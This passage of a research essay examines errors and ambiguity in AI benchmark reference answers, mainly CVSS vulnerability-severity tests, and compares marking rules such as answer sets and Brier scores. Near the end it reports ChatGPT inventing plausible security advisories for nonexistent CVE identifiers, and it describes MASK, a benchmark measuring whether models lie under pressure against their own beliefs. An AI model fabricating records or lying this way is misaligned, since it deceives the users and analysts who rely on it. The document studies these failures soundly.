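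GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the flagged questions by searching a restricted, ranked list of sources. The top tier included the CVE Program, the NVD, CISA and the published technical standards. The second tier consisted of suppliers' security advisories and similar notices, and the top tier prevailed if the two conflicted. GPT-5.4 was to answer "uncertain" when the evidence was insufficient or the conflict remained.

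It judged the reference answer wrong and the models' majority right in 238 cases, the reference right in 653, and both wrong in 16. It left 91 uncertain. The reference was right almost two-thirds of the time, even though at least half of the models had agreed on a different answer. An evaluator who replaced reference answers with the models' majority answer would have introduced far more errors than they removed.

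The 238 confirmed errors are 23.8% of the 998 questions checked. This is the precision of the flags, which means the share of checked flags that pointed to a real error:

- Precision of the flags = 238 / 998 = 23.8%
- Error rate of the tests = all wrong reference answers / 48,662

The second figure is unknown. The 998 questions were flagged because the models disagreed with the reference, so they are not a random sample. If 23.8% of all 48,662 reference answers were wrong, there would be about 11,600 errors, more than ten times the number of flagged questions. The confirmed errors make up only 0.5% of all questions, but this is a minimum because the researchers did not check the other 47,664.

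For ImageNet, such a minimum was far below the estimated full rate. Northcutt and colleagues had experts review a sample of photographs the method had not flagged, and the experts judged 16% to have faulty labels. This raised the estimate for the whole set from about 6% to nearly 20%. In more than half of these missed cases, both the given label and the alternative fitted the photograph.

Two people also checked 50 of GPT-5.4's verdicts, sampled from all four outcomes. They confirmed 46, or 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 97%. GPT-5.4 was wrong on two of the other four, and the evidence it cited was not enough to settle the remaining two. The check gives good reason to trust its verdicts when the sources agree, but weaker support for verdicts that choose between two official sources, because a sample of 50 from eight tests can include only a few such cases.

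Berriche and colleagues point out that CTIBench gives no snapshot date for its vulnerability data. If one of its reference scores differs from the NVD's current score, an auditor can't tell whether the CTIBench team copied it wrongly, which would be a label error, or the NVD changed it afterwards. Berriche and colleagues recommend that every test come with a record of where its reference answers came from and when they were copied.

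### The ruling on CVE-2021-42141

One of the 37 questions that Berriche and colleagues flagged in CTIBench asks for the vector of CVE-2021-42141, a flaw in the tinyDTLS encryption library. The reference answer is the vector that scores 9.8, but most of the models answered with CISA's, which scores 7.5. The verifier noted that the NVD's page lists both assessments and attributed the higher one to the NVD. It reasoned that the reference overstates the harm to Confidentiality and Integrity because the description mentions only denial of service. Berriche and colleagues present the item as a confirmed mislabel.

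The ranking of sources could not settle this case because the NVD and CISA are both in the top tier. The verifier used the description to choose between them, which is reasonable in one respect. CTIBench gives the model no other information, and the description's two sentences are not enough to be confident, as FIRST requires, that an attacker could read or alter data, so 7.5 is the better reading of that text.

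It is harder to say whether 9.8 was a mistake about the flaw, because whoever chose the higher vector may have had a reason that the description leaves out. The only source listed for the ruling is the NVD page that shows both scores. Without evidence from the library's code, the original bug report or the analyst, "uncertain" would have fitted the audit's rules better. The verifier may still be right, but on the evidence it gave, this repair settled a disagreement in CISA's favour. A model that answered 9.8 would now be counted as off by 2.3 points.

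The audit's ruling on CVE-2025-3484, a vulnerability in AthenaBench's set, is much stronger. The reference vector, which scores 7.8, requires local access and another person's help. But according to the description, remote attackers can run their own code without logging in. The Zero Day Initiative, the bug bounty programme that scored the vulnerability as its CNA, rates it 9.8 with an Attack Vector of Network, and according to the verifier, so does the NVD. The verifier found no official source for the 7.8, so replacing it does not require choosing between authorities. The NVD may have first published the lower score and revised it after AthenaBench copied it, in which case the reference was out of date rather than wrong from the start.

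Both rulings count equally towards the 238, so the total mixes at least one disagreement between official bodies with clear errors like the 60-byte packet. The audit has no separate category for disagreements.

### Separating wrong answers from ambiguous ones

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) did use a separate category in *Verifying the Verifiers*, a study of fact verifiers, which are models that decide whether a document supports a given statement. Evaluators use these models to check other models' answers, so errors in testing the verifiers can spread to those checks. The researchers collected 1,749 examples from 14 existing tests, each labeled by whether the document supported the statement.

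Four models judged every example and explained their verdicts. When at least one disagreed with the label, three other AI judges assessed the explanation for completeness, logic and faithfulness. Two human annotators then reviewed each of the 344 examples whose explanations passed all three, and said whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. If neither annotator saw anything debatable, the example counted as mislabelled when both accepted the reasoning and as a model error when both rejected it. After a second round to catch annotators' mistakes, all other examples counted as ambiguous.

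| Outcome | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 117 | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Model error | 68 | 3.9% |

Ambiguous examples outnumbered wrong labels. In one ambiguous example, a news report referred to "United" and the statement to the "Red Devils", a nickname of the football club Manchester United. Whether the report supports the statement depends on how much outside knowledge a reader may use. The researchers put the 159 ambiguous examples into a set called GrayFacts. They corrected the 117 wrong labels among the other 1,590 examples and called that set ClearFacts.

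The rates do not apply to the original tests. Before the sorting, the researchers used a model to discard about 42% of the statements as unverifiable or ambiguous, and they balanced the two labels. They also did not inspect examples that the models had failed to flag.

Seo and colleagues compared verifiers by macro F1, the average of a model's F1 scores on the two labels. Each F1 score combines how often the model was right when it used the label with the share of that label's examples it found. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact verification, ranked second of nine on the uncorrected examples. On ClearFacts its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but it fell to fifth because the general-purpose models gained more. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 and moved from third to second.

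On GrayFacts, with the original labels, MiniCheck came first with 30.9, and o1 scored only 9.4. Seo and colleagues suspect that different tests label ambiguous cases by different conventions. The selection of examples must also have affected the scores, because an example could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of the four flagging models had disagreed with its label. Models that reason like those four were bound to do badly on GrayFacts, and to gain when the researchers removed it. The researchers left the four flagging models out of the ranking for this reason, but o1 is closely related to one of them, o3-mini. The change in ranking therefore shows that the treatment of doubtful examples matters, but it is weaker evidence that the new order is right.

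Other results support the distinction without relying on the disputed labels. The two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts. The human annotators agreed on 52.4% of the inspected examples in the first round. Under Seo and colleagues' rule, CVE-2021-42141 would probably have counted as ambiguous, because an annotator who knew of its two official vectors could hardly say that nothing about it was debatable.

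### What repair can distort

Deleting contested items makes a test easier to mark but less like the work that models do. A security team can't skip a vulnerability just because CISA and the NVD disagree about it. A severity-scoring test could lose many items, since official scores often differ. Flaws in software libraries may be especially likely to be deleted, because their severity depends on how other programs use them. A test without contested items also can't distinguish a model that reports the disagreement from one that invents a reason for a single score. Keeping these items in a separate set, as Seo and colleagues did, avoids most of this harm, although the evaluator still needs a way to mark them.

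Using models to find the errors is a more serious problem. If most models make the same mistake, they will flag correct answers that contradict it and miss wrong answers that match it. All eight models that Feng and colleagues tested got Scope wrong in the CVSS specification's Microsoft Word example, so an audit that relied on them would have flagged the specification's own answer. A careful check of the flagged items can catch false flags like this one, as it did 653 times in the audit of the cybersecurity tests, but it can't catch wrong answers that the models didn't flag.

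This one-sided checking tends to raise scores. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had four models re-label examples from four tests of factual consistency. Where the models as a group disagreed with the original label, two experts reviewed the example without seeing either label. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the test, and the models' measured performance rose by up to 15%.

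Many of those corrections were surely right. When the models were more than 95% confident, the experts sided with them over two-thirds of the time. But where the group agreed with the original label, the researchers accepted it without review. There were only two possible labels, so every correction changed a label to match the group's, which could only raise the group's score. Nahum and colleagues may well be right that models do better than reported, but their procedure could not have shown the opposite. An audit would be fairer if experts also checked a random sample of unflagged items, as Northcutt and colleagues did for ImageNet. The results could also be used to correct the overall score statistically.

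Ranking sources by authority works when a blog post contradicts a published standard, but in severity scoring the question is often which official body judged better, and a ranking doesn't answer that. The 9.8 for CVE-2021-42141 counts as correct if an auditor ranks the NVD above CISA and as an error if CISA ranks higher, but neither ranking adds evidence about tinyDTLS. The tiers in the cybersecurity audit are also hard to apply consistently to suppliers. A supplier's score seems to belong in the top tier when it appears in a CVE record and in the second tier when it appears in the supplier's own advisory, even though the same people may have written both.

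An auditor can defend a correction without ranking the sources if the old answer contradicts arithmetic, the text of the question or every official source. If one competent source still supports the old answer, the auditor needs evidence about the flaw itself to replace it.

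## The case for accepting more than one answer

The evidence needed to settle a disputed score is often missing or private. When it is, an evaluator can keep every answer that a competent source defends and grade the model against all of them. Supporters of this approach regard disagreement among competent sources as information, which is lost when the evaluator keeps only one reference answer.

### Label variation and ambiguous questions

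Part of the argument comes from research on how people label text and images. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, used "human label variation" to mean plausible differences between people who label the same item, excluding mistakes such as lapses of attention. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views can't all be right. A majority vote works well when almost everyone agrees, as on whether a photograph contains a bird, but works badly for judging whether a comment is toxic because it hides how many people thought otherwise. Plank found that even researchers who trained models on people's varied labels mostly still tested the models against one label per item, and she urged dataset builders to publish every person's label.

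Other researchers reached a similar position by studying ambiguous questions. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of the test questions had several. The first Harry Potter film, for example, came out on 4 November 2001 if the question means the London premiere, and on 16 November if it means the general release. A model had to find all the answers and, in the full version of the task, rewrite the question to fit each one. If it gives m answers, and c of them are among the n reference answers, its marks are:

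- Precision = c / m
- Recall = c / n
- F1 = 2c / (m + n)

A wrong extra answer lowers precision, a missing answer lowers recall, and either lowers F1.

Each Harry Potter date is correct for one reading of the question, so a more exact question has a single answer. Rewording won't always work for severity scores, because two analysts can read "How severe is this flaw?" in the same way and still choose different vectors.

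Researchers have since developed the idea in several ways. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposes that a model ask which meaning the user intends, and provides 5,653 ambiguous questions for the purpose. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) points out that some clear questions have no finite list of correct answers. Severity scoring avoids that problem, since CVSS allows only 2,592 vectors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical check on whether labellers are all trying to report the same truth or each have a separate one. Severity scoring may involve some of both, because the faulty code is the same everywhere but suppliers build it into different products.

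### Five vectors for the runC flaw

CVE-2019-5736 is a good test of the approach. It is a vulnerability in runC, the program that Docker and other container products use to start containers, which are packages of software that run in isolation from the rest of the computer. An attacker with root access (full administrative control) inside a container could overwrite runC on the host computer and so gain root access there too.

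Zhang and colleagues list vectors from the NVD and from SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical, three companies that distribute versions of Linux. They also asked two analysts at a CNA, who had carried out the attack themselves, to score it. All five vectors have Attack Vector: Local, User Interaction: Required, Scope: Changed and High for all three kinds of harm. They differ only on Attack Complexity and Privileges Required. Impact is therefore 6.048 in every case, and the rest of the calculation is:

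- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × AC × PR × 0.62
- Base score = Roundup(1.08 × (6.048 + Exploitability))

| Source | Attack Complexity | Privileges Required | Exploitability | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUSE | High (0.44) | Low (0.68) | 0.839 | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High (0.44) | None (0.85) | 1.048 | 7.7 |
| NVD | Low (0.77) | None (0.85) | 1.835 | 8.6 |
| Canonical | Low (0.77) | None (0.85) | 1.835 | 8.6 |
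| Analysts who carried out the attack | Low (0.77) | High (0.50) | 1.079 | 7.7 |

All five scores fall in the High level, so a question about the flaw's severity level is not a contested item, but a question about its score or vector is. The two scores of 7.7 agree by coincidence, since Red Hat describes a difficult attack that needs no prior access and the analysts describe an easy one that needs a lot of it.

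Each position can be defended. The analysts chose High for Privileges Required because the attack needs root access inside the container. An analyst could answer that an attacker who supplies a malicious container and waits for a victim to start it needs no account on the victim's computer. On Attack Complexity, Red Hat's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019) notes that SELinux, a Linux security feature, mitigates the flaw on one of the company's main products when set to enforce its rules. That could explain why Red Hat chose High, although the company gives no reason.

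### Four marking rules

Answer-set marking counts an answer as correct if it matches any source on a list. For runC, the list has four different vectors, since the NVD's and Canonical's are identical. A model that gives either SUSE's vector or the NVD's is marked correct. SimpleQA Verified uses numeric ranges, but under answer-set marking a value between two listed answers doesn't count, so a score of 8.0 is marked wrong.

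Named-source marking names the source in the question, as in "What CVSS v3 base score did Red Hat give CVE-2019-5736?" The only correct answer is then 7.7. The grader should also compare vectors. Otherwise, a model that reasoned its way to the analysts' vector would get credit for knowing Red Hat's.

A question that names the organisation can still have more than one correct answer. SUSE's page for the flaw shows both a CVSS score of 7.5, which is High, and SUSE's own rating of "moderate". Canonical gives the flaw a "medium" priority in Ubuntu, its version of Linux. It bases priorities on factors such as the number of affected users, and treats them as distinct from CVSS scores. The NVD's score is 8.6 under version 3 of CVSS but 9.3 under version 2. A good question therefore specifies the organisation, the rating scale, its version and the date.

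If a model can't look up or remember the record, named-source marking tests whether it can predict how that source judges. Models appear able to do this. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which models predicted particular people's labels for tasks such as detecting irony. One team (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*) found that language models predict a person's labels well when the prompt includes examples of that person's earlier labels. In severity scoring, Zhang and colleagues cite work in which language models learned individual CNAs' habits with over 70% accuracy.

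Distance marking gives partial credit according to how far the answer is from the nearest source. For a model's vector v and a list of sources S, the distance is the smallest number of metrics on which v differs from any source:

D(v) = min over s in S of Σₖ [vₖ ≠ sₖ]

The bracket equals 1 if the two vectors differ on metric k and 0 if they agree. Zhang and colleagues use the same count to compare CNAs with the NVD, and the NVD uses a similar one. Its *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Canonical Ltd. as of 07/03/2026* (2026) lists "6 of 8" for one pair of vectors, beside the NVD analyst's reason for a difference.

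Counting the metrics that differ ignores how much each difference changes the score. Suppose a model copies the NVD's runC vector but changes Attack Vector to Network. It differs from the NVD on one metric, but its score is 9.6, which is one point higher and rated Critical. Another model chooses High for both Attack Complexity and Privileges Required. It also differs from the nearest source, SUSE, on one metric, but its score of 7.2 is only 0.3 lower. An evaluator can report the smallest gap in points, min |score(v) − score(s)|, alongside the number of metrics.

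Distribution marking compares the model's probabilities with the spread of the sources. The evaluator asks the model how likely each vector is, or samples its answer many times and counts. If pₖ is the model's probability for vector k and qₖ is the share of sources that chose it, the Brier score is:

B = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²

A perfect match scores 0, and the worst possible score is 2. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses this form to compare models with human labellers. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. To see why, imagine drawing one source at random and comparing the model's probabilities with 1 for that source's vector and 0 for every other. The average result over many draws is:

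Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)² + 1 − Σₖ qₖ²

The model can't influence the last two terms, so it does best when every pₖ equals qₖ.

With all five runC sources, q is 0.4 for the vector that the NVD and Canonical share and 0.2 for each of the other three. A model that is certain of the NVD's vector scores 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. A model that gives each of the four vectors a probability of 25% scores 0.15² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.03, which is much better. Marking against the NVD alone reverses the order, and the certain model scores 0 while the other scores 0.75. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) argues more generally that a single label chosen by vote is the wrong target for a model's confidence when competent people differ.

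The table compares the rules for six answers, each from a model that is certain of its vector.

| Model's vector | Score | Any listed source | Named source (Red Hat) | Distance to nearest source | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The NVD's | 8.6 | Correct | Incorrect | 0 | 0.48 |
| SUSE's | 7.5 | Correct | Incorrect | 0 | 0.88 |
| Red Hat's | 7.7 | Correct | Correct | 0 | 0.88 |
| The analysts' | 7.7 | Correct | Incorrect | 0 | 0.88 |
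| High on both disputed metrics | 7.2 | Incorrect | Incorrect | 1 metric, 0.3 points | 1.28 |
| The NVD's, with Attack Vector: Network | 9.6 | Incorrect | Incorrect | 1 metric, 1.0 points | 1.28 |

The Brier score treats the last two answers alike because it counts only exact matches. For ordered scales, Leonardelli and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. On runC's scores, that distance is 0.82 points for the 7.2 and 1.58 for the 9.6. However, the Wasserstein distance isn't a proper scoring rule, which is a problem when the sources are a small sample of a wider group. If a model's estimate is a 70% chance that the one source on file chose 7.7 and a 30% chance that it chose 8.6, the model gets a better expected score by reporting 100% for 7.7.

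The choice of proper scoring rule can also change which model ranks first. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting models with five proper rules. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error. The study concerns training, but an evaluator who could choose the rule after seeing the models' results would have much the same freedom as one who could choose the reference.

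A model's probabilities can also be hard to interpret, because a split between two vectors may reflect uncertainty about which is right or disagreement among competent sources. *MAQA* (2024), a study of questions with several correct answers, found that methods for measuring a model's uncertainty work less well on such questions. Distribution marking is clearest when the model is prompted for the share of sources that chose each vector, because a vector chosen by 40% of sources doesn't necessarily have a 40% chance of being right.

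### Longer lists and easier marks

Critics object that accepting more answers makes it easier to be marked right by guessing. Adding a source to the list can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and it can never increase the distance to the nearest source. Random guessing is a small problem when the model has to give a whole vector, since four acceptable vectors out of 2,592 give it a chance of about 0.15%. Consistent bias is a bigger problem. Language models tend to score flaws too high, and a model that does this will often match whichever source scored highest, such as the 8.6 for runC or the 9.8 for the tinyDTLS flaw. Answer-set marking would then count the biased scores as correct.

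AmbigQA's F1 has a similar weakness. The runC sources use two values for Attack Complexity and three for Privileges Required, which makes six combinations. A model that lists all six includes the four real vectors and two that no source gives, and its F1 is 0.80. A model that lists only the NVD's and SUSE's vectors, both real, gets 0.67.

Evaluators can limit the damage by fixing the list of accepted answers in advance and recording which source each model answer matched. A model that nearly always matches the highest score probably has a bias. Evaluators can also calculate the accuracy of a program that always chooses the more severe value, and judge models by how far they exceed that accuracy.

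The list of accepted answers should come from people who haven't seen the model's answers. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, asked workers to check links between names in a text and Wikipedia pages. Some links came from two models and others from the reference answers. The workers accepted nearly all of them, and they accepted the models' links at least as often as the reference links. Ding and colleagues reasonably conclude that exact matching had been too strict. But they note that people tend to accept whatever option they are shown, so approval after the fact is weak evidence that an answer belongs on the list.

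### Listed sources that are wrong

A competent source can make a plain mistake, and if the list of accepted answers includes it, an AI gets credit for repeating it. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tested a way to remove such mistakes without requiring annotators to agree. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they read all the explanations, including their own, without names attached and judged which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

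The annotators gave 878 different labels across the 500 pairs, then changed their minds about 129 of them, or 15%. The remaining 749 averaged 1.5 labels per pair. The 15% isn't a general error rate, because the researchers chose pairs that people were known to disagree about. But the results do show that competent people's answers can contain both mistakes and real variation, and that those people can recognize some of their own mistakes.

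An evaluator could ask SUSE, Red Hat and the NVD to do the same for runC, starting with the Privileges Required metric. Red Hat and the NVD are wrong to choose None if root access inside the container counts as a privilege, and the analysts are wrong if only access to the host counts. Until someone settles the point, answer-set marking may be giving credit for an error. Marking against the NVD alone is riskier, because it would count the analysts' vector as wrong even if it were the only correct one.

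Some errors are easier to exclude. A list limited to scores with a traceable official source would have left out AthenaBench's 7.8 for CVE-2025-3484.

### Sources that copy one another

Canonical republished the NVD's vector, so the five sources in the table contain only four assessments. Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019), the public page for the flaw, gives the 8.6 without a source, but the file behind Canonical's own tracker, Canonical's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019), labels the vector "nvd". An Ubuntu developer also mentions the practice of including the NVD's score in the tracker's data (Beattie, in *check-cves should compute and display CVSS score for triage*).

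Removing the copy leaves answer-set and distance marking unchanged, because a duplicate vector adds no new answer to the list. It does change distribution marking. Each of the four vectors now has a 25% share, so a model that is certain of any one of them scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. With the copy included, certainty about the NVD's vector scored 0.48 and certainty about SUSE's scored 0.88. The NVD vector's advantage came entirely from counting one assessment twice.

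The copy also weakens one of Zhang and colleagues' explanations. They suggest that the analysts agreed with Canonical on Attack Complexity because the analysts had carried out the attack on Ubuntu. If Canonical's value came from the NVD, it is not evidence of how Canonical judged the flaw on Ubuntu.

Oracle's score may also be a copy. Its *CVE-2019-5736* (2019) gives the same 8.6, calls the score preliminary and refers readers to the NVD. Evaluators have to check where each score came from for each flaw. They can't just drop Canonical from every list, because the NVD's statistics show that Canonical scores some flaws itself.

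Counting how often an answer appears in print would make the problem worse. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes sets of factual questions whose reference probabilities come from how often each answer occurs alongside the question's keywords in large collections of text. These probabilities have the advantage of not depending on any model's output. For severity scores, though, this method would give the most weight to whichever score other websites had copied most.

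### Blended vectors

Combining sources can produce an answer that none of them gave. The average of the five runC scores is 8.02, which isn't a possible CVSS score. Grading each metric separately can cause the same problem less obviously. If the grader accepts any value that some source chose for that metric, all six combinations of Attack Complexity and Privileges Required count as correct. The vector with High on both is one of them, and it scores 7.2, lower than any of the five sources' scores.

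Requiring an answer to match one whole vector avoids this, but it can reject a sensible answer when the list of vectors is incomplete. The other unlisted combination takes Low for Attack Complexity from the NVD and Low for Privileges Required from SUSE, which gives a base score of 8.2. Cybersecurity Help, which runs a smaller vulnerability database, published that combination, with a final score of 7.6 after adjustments for factors such as the availability of a fix. An evaluator who had listed only the larger bodies' vectors would have treated it as a mix that nobody had published.

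A model could produce the same vector by analyzing the attack or by combining two partly memorized records. Under each of the four rules, both methods would get the same score, because only the answer is scored.

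## The case for checking what an answer rests on

An evaluator who scores only the final answer can't tell whether a model worked out a vector or pieced it together from half-remembered records. Some researchers therefore examine the basis of the answer. Agreement with a reference answer is a poor test for fabrication or dishonesty, because a model can invent a score that happens to match the official one or have a good reason to differ from it.

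### Claims that a dated record can settle

The method starts by splitting an answer into separate claims. CVE-2021-42141, the tinyDTLS flaw, has official scores of 9.8 and 7.5, so the claim "this flaw scores 9.8" is contested. But anyone with a dated copy of the NVD's page can check the claim "the NVD lists a score of 9.8 for this flaw" without deciding which score is better.

| Claim about CVE-2021-42141 | What settles it | Result |
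|---|---|---|
| The identifier belongs to a published vulnerability | The CVE List | True since January 2024 |
| The NVD's page lists a score of 9.8 | A dated copy of the page | True |
| MITRE scored the flaw at 8.6 | The CVE record | False, since MITRE published no score |
| CISA's vector works out at 9.8 | The CVSS formula | False, since it works out at 7.5 |
| The flaw is Critical | A judgement about the possible harm | Contested |

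Only the last claim depends on how severe the flaw is. The arithmetic check that Feng and colleagues used is the most certain of the others because it needs only the model's own vector and the published formula.

Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more work, and evaluators often automate it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, did this for paragraph-length answers. One model broke each answer into short claims, a search step found related Wikipedia passages, and a model then decided whether the passages supported each claim. On average, the passages supported 71% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers and 57% of those in Llama 3.1-405B's.

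People can also disagree about whether evidence supports an answer, as the ambiguous examples in Seo and colleagues' study showed. A model judging support may be swayed by the text it reads. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026), which describes a system for finding new versions of known flaws, raises this problem for AI-written vulnerability reports. The system's verifier goes back to the code, traces the path from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation and, where it can, runs a test exploit in an isolated environment. It leaves conditions it can't confirm in the report, marked as unresolved. A similar test on tinyDTLS might show whether the faulty handshake exposes any data, and so whether the 9.8 score is justified.

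A simpler check looks for invented details. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) studies rules that language models write for detecting network intrusions. It flags a rule if its description mentions a CVE identifier that was neither in the prompt nor linked to one that was, or if the rule contains an unfamiliar internet address. Prompts based on CVE records led to very few invented details, but the rate rose quickly when the prompts included sample exploit code. Most of the invented details were addresses. This check catches only the obvious cases, and *Beyond the Syntax* relies on human experts to find subtler ones.

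### Hallucination without factual error

Bang and colleagues argue that hallucination and factual error should be measured against different references. An evaluator finds factual errors by comparing the answer with the world, which requires an outside authority and can be controversial. The evaluator finds hallucinations by comparing the answer with what the model had access to. Bang and colleagues call a hallucination "extrinsic" if it is inconsistent with the training data and "intrinsic" if it is inconsistent with the prompt.

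Their examples show that a factual error is not always a hallucination, or the reverse. In one, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Games in Paris, this is a factual error but not a hallucination, because it fits the training data. In another, a document in the prompt places the 2024 Games on Mars. Asked where they took place according to the document, the model answers "Paris". This is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

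They also exclude controversial claims that have support in the training data. A model trained on the NVD's page for CVE-2021-42141 would not be hallucinating if it answered 9.8 or 7.5, but it would be if it attributed an 8.6 to MITRE. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts this distinction and uses the HalluLens tasks to compare methods of estimating a model's uncertainty.

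The definition is hard to apply because outside evaluators can rarely search a model's training data. HalluLens avoids this problem by assuming that leading models have trained on Wikipedia. Its short-answer test generates 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages for each evaluation, so that models can't have memorized them. GPT-4o declined to answer 4% of the questions and was wrong on 45% of those it attempted. Llama 3.1-405B declined 57% and was wrong on 27% of the rest.

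Those "hallucinations" are still mismatches with a reference answer. If a model repeated a different answer from another source in its training data, HalluLens would count that answer as a hallucination even though its own definition excludes it. This is probably uncommon for questions about Wikipedia pages but would be common for severity scores. The definition also suits reported facts better than judgements. A vector that a model works out for a new flaw won't appear in its training data, but the model hasn't made it up in any objectionable sense.

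Questions about things that don't exist avoid the first problem. HalluLens invents some names by mixing parts of real ones, as in the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and checks them against a fixed list of real names. The correct response is that the model has no information. Any details it gives are hallucinations, whatever its training data contained.

### Security advisories for invented identifiers

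In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to CVE identifiers. They drew 100 real identifiers at random from the security advisories of the code-sharing site GitHub. They used a short program to generate another 100 in the same format, keeping only those that the NVD did not list. They then asked ChatGPT for an advisory on each of the 200, with a title, affected product, severity, weakness type, publication date and description. The tests ran from April to June 2024, and the paper does not name the version of ChatGPT.

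One evaluator judged whether each advisory was "reliable", meaning consistent and believable. ChatGPT produced reliable advisories for 96 of the 100 real identifiers and 97 of the invented ones. The label is misleading because it measures plausibility, not truth. When the evaluator compared the advisories for the real identifiers with the originals, 95 of the descriptions were totally different, so at least 91 advisories were both believable and about something else. Testing only the invented identifiers would not have shown that the model made things up just as readily about real ones.

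Abdullah and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether each invented identifier was real or fake, and it flagged none as fake. With 100 trials, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 3%. They report no matching figure for real identifiers, and a model that called every identifier real would get the same result without recognising any of them.

In a third test, the researchers gave ChatGPT an advisory and asked for its identifier. It gave the correct identifier for 94 of the 100 real advisories, but for only one of the advisories it had written itself about the same flaws. But ChatGPT may have copied some of the 94 correct answers, because the sample advisory in the paper has the identifier in its first line and the researchers don't mention removing it. When ChatGPT was given the advisories it had written for invented identifiers, 90 of its 100 answers were identifiers that were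 also missing from the database.

The prompt probably made fabrication more likely, because it required ChatGPT to fill in every field and return no other text, leaving little room to say that it knew nothing about the identifier. A fairer test would allow "no record found" as an answer and report how often the model used it for both real and invented identifiers. The results are also more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about current models, especially those that can search the web. The useful test for a model with web search would be whether it looks up the identifier and accurately reports what it finds.

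An identifier with no record is not necessarily invented. MITRE reserved CVE-2021-42141 more than two years before it published the record, so anyone who searched the NVD for it in 2022 would have found nothing and might have called it fake. An identifier can also be missing because the CVE Program has rejected it, or because one database has not caught up with another. Abdullah and colleagues checked their invented identifiers only against the NVD, so a few may have been reserved. An evaluator can reduce this risk by also checking the CVE List and by recording "not found on this date" instead of "does not exist".

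The objection matters less for the rest of an advisory. If an identifier is reserved and nobody has published anything about the flaw, a model that names the affected product and the date of publication has no public basis for those details. The evaluator can count them as fabricated without knowing whether the identifier will later be assigned to a real flaw. The exception would be if private details had leaked into the training data. There is some reason to consider this, since Abdullah and colleagues cite a Reddit discussion about users who asked ChatGPT for details of reserved identifiers.

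### Asking the same question again

A model that has learned a fact should usually give the same answer twice, but one that is making up details will often change them, so repeating a question can expose fabrication without a reference answer. Sending ChatGPT's own advisories back to it was a test of this kind. Its one success in 100 is a sign that the advisories had no stable connection to the identifiers.

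Asking a model related questions can reveal more than repeating the same question. The two official vectors for CVE-2021-42141 differ only on Confidentiality and Integrity. If a model scores the flaw at 9.8, an evaluator can ask whether an attacker could read the encrypted traffic and whether they could change it. A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted its own score, whichever official score is better.

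But a model can be consistently wrong. Asking again would probably not have exposed the mistake about Scope that all eight of Feng and colleagues' models made in the Microsoft Word example. A model can also be inconsistent for a good reason. Suppose it answers 9.8 with probability p and 7.5 otherwise. The chance that three independent answers agree is:

P(all three agree) = p³ + (1 − p)³

The three answers agree 73% of the time when p is 0.9, but only 37% of the time when p is 0.7. A 70/30 split is a reasonable response to a flaw with two defensible scores, yet a rule requiring three matching answers would reject the model in most trials. An evaluator should worry more about a model whose answers are scattered over scores that no source has published.

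### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses consistency to measure honesty. It tests whether a model will contradict its own belief under pressure. It defines a belief as the answer a model gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided its answers to related questions are consistent. This working definition doesn't require models to believe things as people do.

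Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known truth value, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For most of them, the test has four steps:

1. The evaluator gives the model a "pressure prompt", such as a role or task in which the truth would be inconvenient, and records its statement, S.
2. The evaluator asks about the proposition three times in a neutral setting, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers are consistent, they give the belief, B.
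3. A second model converts the statement and the belief into values for the proposition.
4. A program compares the values and records a lie if S differs from B.

In one group of examples, the pressure prompt supplies the facts, so the evaluator skips the neutral questions. The ground truth, T, matters only for accuracy, the share of examples where the model's belief, B, equals T. A wrong T would therefore distort a model's accuracy but not its honesty score, which is one minus the share of lies. If a model believes a false statement and repeats it under pressure, MASK counts the model as inaccurate but honest.

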